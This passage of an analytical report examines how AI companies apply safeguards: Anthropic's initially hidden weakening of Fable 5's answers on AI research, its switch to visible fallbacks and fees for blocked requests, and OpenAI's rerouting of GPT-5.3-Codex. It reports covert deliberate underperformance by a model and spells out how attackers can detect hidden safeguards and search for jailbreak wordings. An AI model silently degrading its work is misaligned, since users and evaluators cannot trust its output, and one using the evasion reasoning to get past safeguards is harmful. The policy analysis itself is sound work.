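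Anthropic does something similar with its visible cybersecurity classifiers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. Many jailbreaks get a request only slightly past the classifier, so they work only on requests in this margin and not on the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The larger margin fits Anthropic's argument that visible safeguards have to be broad, but the company also had another reason to be cautious, because Fable 5 was more capable than earlier public models.

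### How an attacker could detect a weaker answer

Hiding the safeguard doesn't prevent verification, but it makes verification slower. Suppose a rival AI company has a set of coding tasks, of which Fable 5 normally solves 60% and the weakened version 45%. The company rewords its requests and wants to know whether they now escape the safeguard. With a visible fallback, a single request shows this. With a hidden one, the company has to compare success rates. For the difference of 15 percentage points to equal two standard errors, it needs

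n = 4 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 87

attempts with each wording. A search that takes 660,000 queries when every block is visible, like the UK AI Security Institute's, would take about 57 million if each query needed 87 attempts. Unlike hiding a classifier's scores, this also makes the final check longer.

But a company that builds language models can easily run 87 attempts to check one wording. It also has the expertise to recognise poor work and can automate many of the tests. If Fable 5 writes code for a chip, for instance, the company can measure how fast the code runs. Other weaknesses would be much harder to find. A bad choice in the design of a training run might only show after weeks of expensive computing, and the company might not know whether Fable 5 was to blame. As with false answers, the secrecy would have been most useful where answers are slow and expensive to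 test.

No one appears to have published a test of how much the secrecy hindered attackers. In a useful test, skilled teams would try to get past the same classifier with and without notices, and researchers would compare how many queries they needed. The real safeguard ran too briefly to provide much evidence. Anthropic began replacing it within days and suspended both models on 12 June because of US export controls. The models returned on 1 July.

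### The critics' case

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued in Interconnects that Anthropic was misleading its users. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted Anthropic's right to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, even though those filters seemed very sensitive, and asked why it hadn't openly restricted AI research too. He said he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field.

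Anthropic's low estimate of affected traffic does little to resolve this. Suppose Fable 5 answers 10% of requests poorly for ordinary reasons, and every answer the safeguard weakens is also poor. The safeguard would then cause about 0.3% of poor answers across all traffic, but about 81% in an organization where it affected 30% of requests. A researcher who gets a poor answer doesn't know which figure applies, and may reasonably stop relying on the model for this work.

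The secrecy could also have distorted outside evaluations. In Anthropic's test on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% without the extra safeguards and Fable 5 scored 84.3% with them. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of the trials, which helps explain the difference. If the safeguard had been hidden, an outside evaluator would have seen only the lower score and might have concluded that the model was less capable.

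Tests of a model's ability to do AI research would have been the most vulnerable, because they contain the kind of request the hidden safeguard targeted. Governments and researchers use such tests to judge whether AI systems could speed up their own development. An evaluator could avoid the problem by using Mythos 5, but only with Anthropic's permission.

Other critics cared more about the power the policy gave Anthropic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected several of their objections. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. In his view, this would keep advancing the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. He suggested the opposite policy, in which the leading company gives others access to its best model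 but doesn't use it for frontier research itself.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that Anthropic's "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI risks to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the restrictions could hold back medical research that involves building AI.

Howard's and Neyshabur's objections apply to open restrictions as well as secret ones, but secrecy makes any abuse of power harder to challenge. A developer who sees a block can complain, appeal or use another company's model, and journalists can collect examples of unreasonable blocks. When the company hides its interventions, outsiders have to trust its account of how narrow they are. Anthropic disclosed the policy in the system card, where critics found it, but they still couldn't tell which answers had been weakened.

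### The reversal and its price

Anthropic announced the change on 10 June, one day after the release. It apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Its revised system card, dated 11 June, describes a visible fallback for frontier language model development.

The quick replacement suggests that secrecy hadn't saved Anthropic much development time. The main drawback was probably more false positives. Anthropic acknowledged in the revised card that it had prioritized robustness and coverage to release Fable 5 sooner, and promised to make the classifiers more precise later. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, said the launch safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy".

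Anthropic hasn't published a false positive rate for either version of the safeguard, so outsiders can't calculate how many extra requests the visible version blocks by mistake. As with false answers, though, a hidden mistake does more harm than a visible one, and could easily do more harm than ten. An engineer who knows that Opus 4.8 wrote an answer can try another model, but one who unknowingly receives weakened code may build on it for weeks.

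Lambert praised Anthropic for acting quickly but said this didn't fully restore trust. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions.

An operator could compromise by delaying the notice. If it told users about weakened answers a day later, an attacker who needed 1,000 steps, each depending on the previous result, would take almost three years. An attacker who could test many wordings at once would lose far less time. Honest users would eventually learn which answers to distrust, but some would already have used them. The delay might be acceptable for background research but a bad idea for code that a company installs the same afternoon.

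### What users see after a fallback

In Anthropic's apps, a notice now explains that the model has switched, and a label shows which model answered. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. If they do, a block pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to another model themselves.

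The notice may still leave an honest user unsure what went wrong. The classifiers scan the model's whole input, including files, search results and remembered information, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a block. If an engineer uploads a long report and one paragraph triggers the classifier, rewording the question won't help.

Developers who use the API get a refusal by default instead of a fallback. On launch day, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) listed three reasons the API could give for a refusal: cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Frontier language model development was not on the list because Anthropic was still secretly weakening answers on that topic. A later June edition of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* added it.

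Developers can ask the API to automatically retry a refused request on another model. The response then names the model that answered and marks where it took over. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software counts these fallbacks in each test, so researchers can separate Fable 5's own results from those of its replacement.

Attackers see the same information, including which subject the classifier detected and whether it acted before the answer began or partway through. As with Anthropic's earlier classifiers, they probably learn more from the timing than from the subject.

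Anthropic has kept this approach for newer models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar classifiers for frontier language model development in Claude Opus 5.5, which visibly falls back to Opus 5. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block attempts to extract their reasoning without falling back to another model.

### Charges for blocked requests

In June, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that it blocked before the model wrote anything, and didn't count them towards a customer's rate limits. An attacker could therefore collect refusals for free. By September, it was charging for these blocks in three categories: biology, frontier language model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Blocks for cybersecurity and other harms remained free. All blocked requests now count towards rate limits.

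Anthropic's help page says the charges are meant to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". An attacker can still verify an attempt with one request, because the charges don't hide the outcome. But every failed attempt now costs money, so the charges add up over a long search.

The table uses Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens. The shortest request has 412 tokens, the length of an example in Anthropic's documentation.

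| Length of each blocked request | Cost of one | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 412 tokens | 0.4 cents | $412 |
| 5,000 tokens | 5 cents | $5,000 |
| 50,000 tokens | 50 cents | $50,000 |

A few hundred dollars might discourage a hobbyist, but even $50,000 is a small expense for a company developing a frontier model, so the charge is weakest against the rivals that worried Anthropic most. Someone using stolen credentials wouldn't pay it either, because the bill would go to the account's owner. Counting blocked requests towards rate limits may be more effective, because it also slows down rich attackers unless they spread their requests over many accounts.

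Honest users pay for requests that Anthropic's classifiers block by mistake. Suppose a biotechnology company sends 2,000 requests a day, each with 30,000 tokens of documents, and the classifiers block 5% of the requests before the answer begins. The company would pay $30 a day for the 100 refusals, plus the price of any answers from the fallback model. Anthropic credits part of the extra cost of switching models, but the customer still pays for both attempts.

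The current version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says the company charges only in categories where it measures few false positives. This spares security professionals the charge, since their routine work often resembles an attack. But the low false-positive rate for biology may depend on what Anthropic counts as a false positive. Its help page warns that Fable 5 blocks "a large fraction" of biology questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, and advises against using the model for professional biology research and drug development. A chemist designing a medicine might consider such a block a mistake even if Anthropic counts it as intended.

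Charging for mistaken blocks also gives a company less financial reason to fix them. Anthropic could reduce this problem by refunding customers who successfully challenge a block. It could also make the first few blocks each month free, which would spare most honest users the charge but barely help an attacker whose search fails thousands of times.

### OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had a similar dispute four months before Anthropic. On 5 February, it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). This was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a level in its safety framework that requires extra safeguards. When classifiers detected suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI sent the traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

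OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* told users that this could happen and that it might affect legitimate work. But at first, only a test version of Codex's command-line program showed a notice when it happened. OpenAI promised notices in its other products within days. Until then, their users had to check technical logs to see which model had answered.

One user did so on 12 February. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, they wrote that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. They turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered. They could confirm their suspicion because OpenAI had substituted another model, whose name appeared in the log. A Fable 5 user who checked the logs in June would probably have found only Fable 5's name, because Anthropic was altering that model's answers instead of substituting another model.

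OpenAI initially rerouted whole accounts rather than only the suspicious requests, so a developer could lose GPT-5.3-Codex for ordinary programming too. Affected users could regain access by verifying their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI said it planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

Some accounts had apparently done nothing suspicious. In a forum discussion started by usefulposter, another user said that a bug had wrongly flagged people for cyber abuse and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. The comment is unconfirmed, but Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, also found dozens of complaints on Codex's public GitHub page about false positives. OpenAI had expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Its guide gives no number of wrongly flagged accounts, and complaints can't be used to count them,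 since many affected users may never have noticed or reported the problem.

By late April, according to Vaughan, both the command-line program and the Codex app showed a notice when OpenAI rerouted a request. Repeated flags could still lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests. An attacker could see each switch, but after enough of them would get only GPT-5.2, even for requests that GPT-5.3-Codex would otherwise have answered. Rerouting a whole account works much like closing it after a set number of flags.

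For its more recent cybersecurity models, OpenAI returns an explicit error through the API. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily cut off a customer whose suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. Requests then return an error code that refers to the company's cyber policy. Customers who think the restriction is a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven days end.

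Developers can attach a separate identifier to each of their users. OpenAI may then restrict only the user responsible, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organization. A software company with 10,000 customers could lose access for all of them because one customer was testing attacks.
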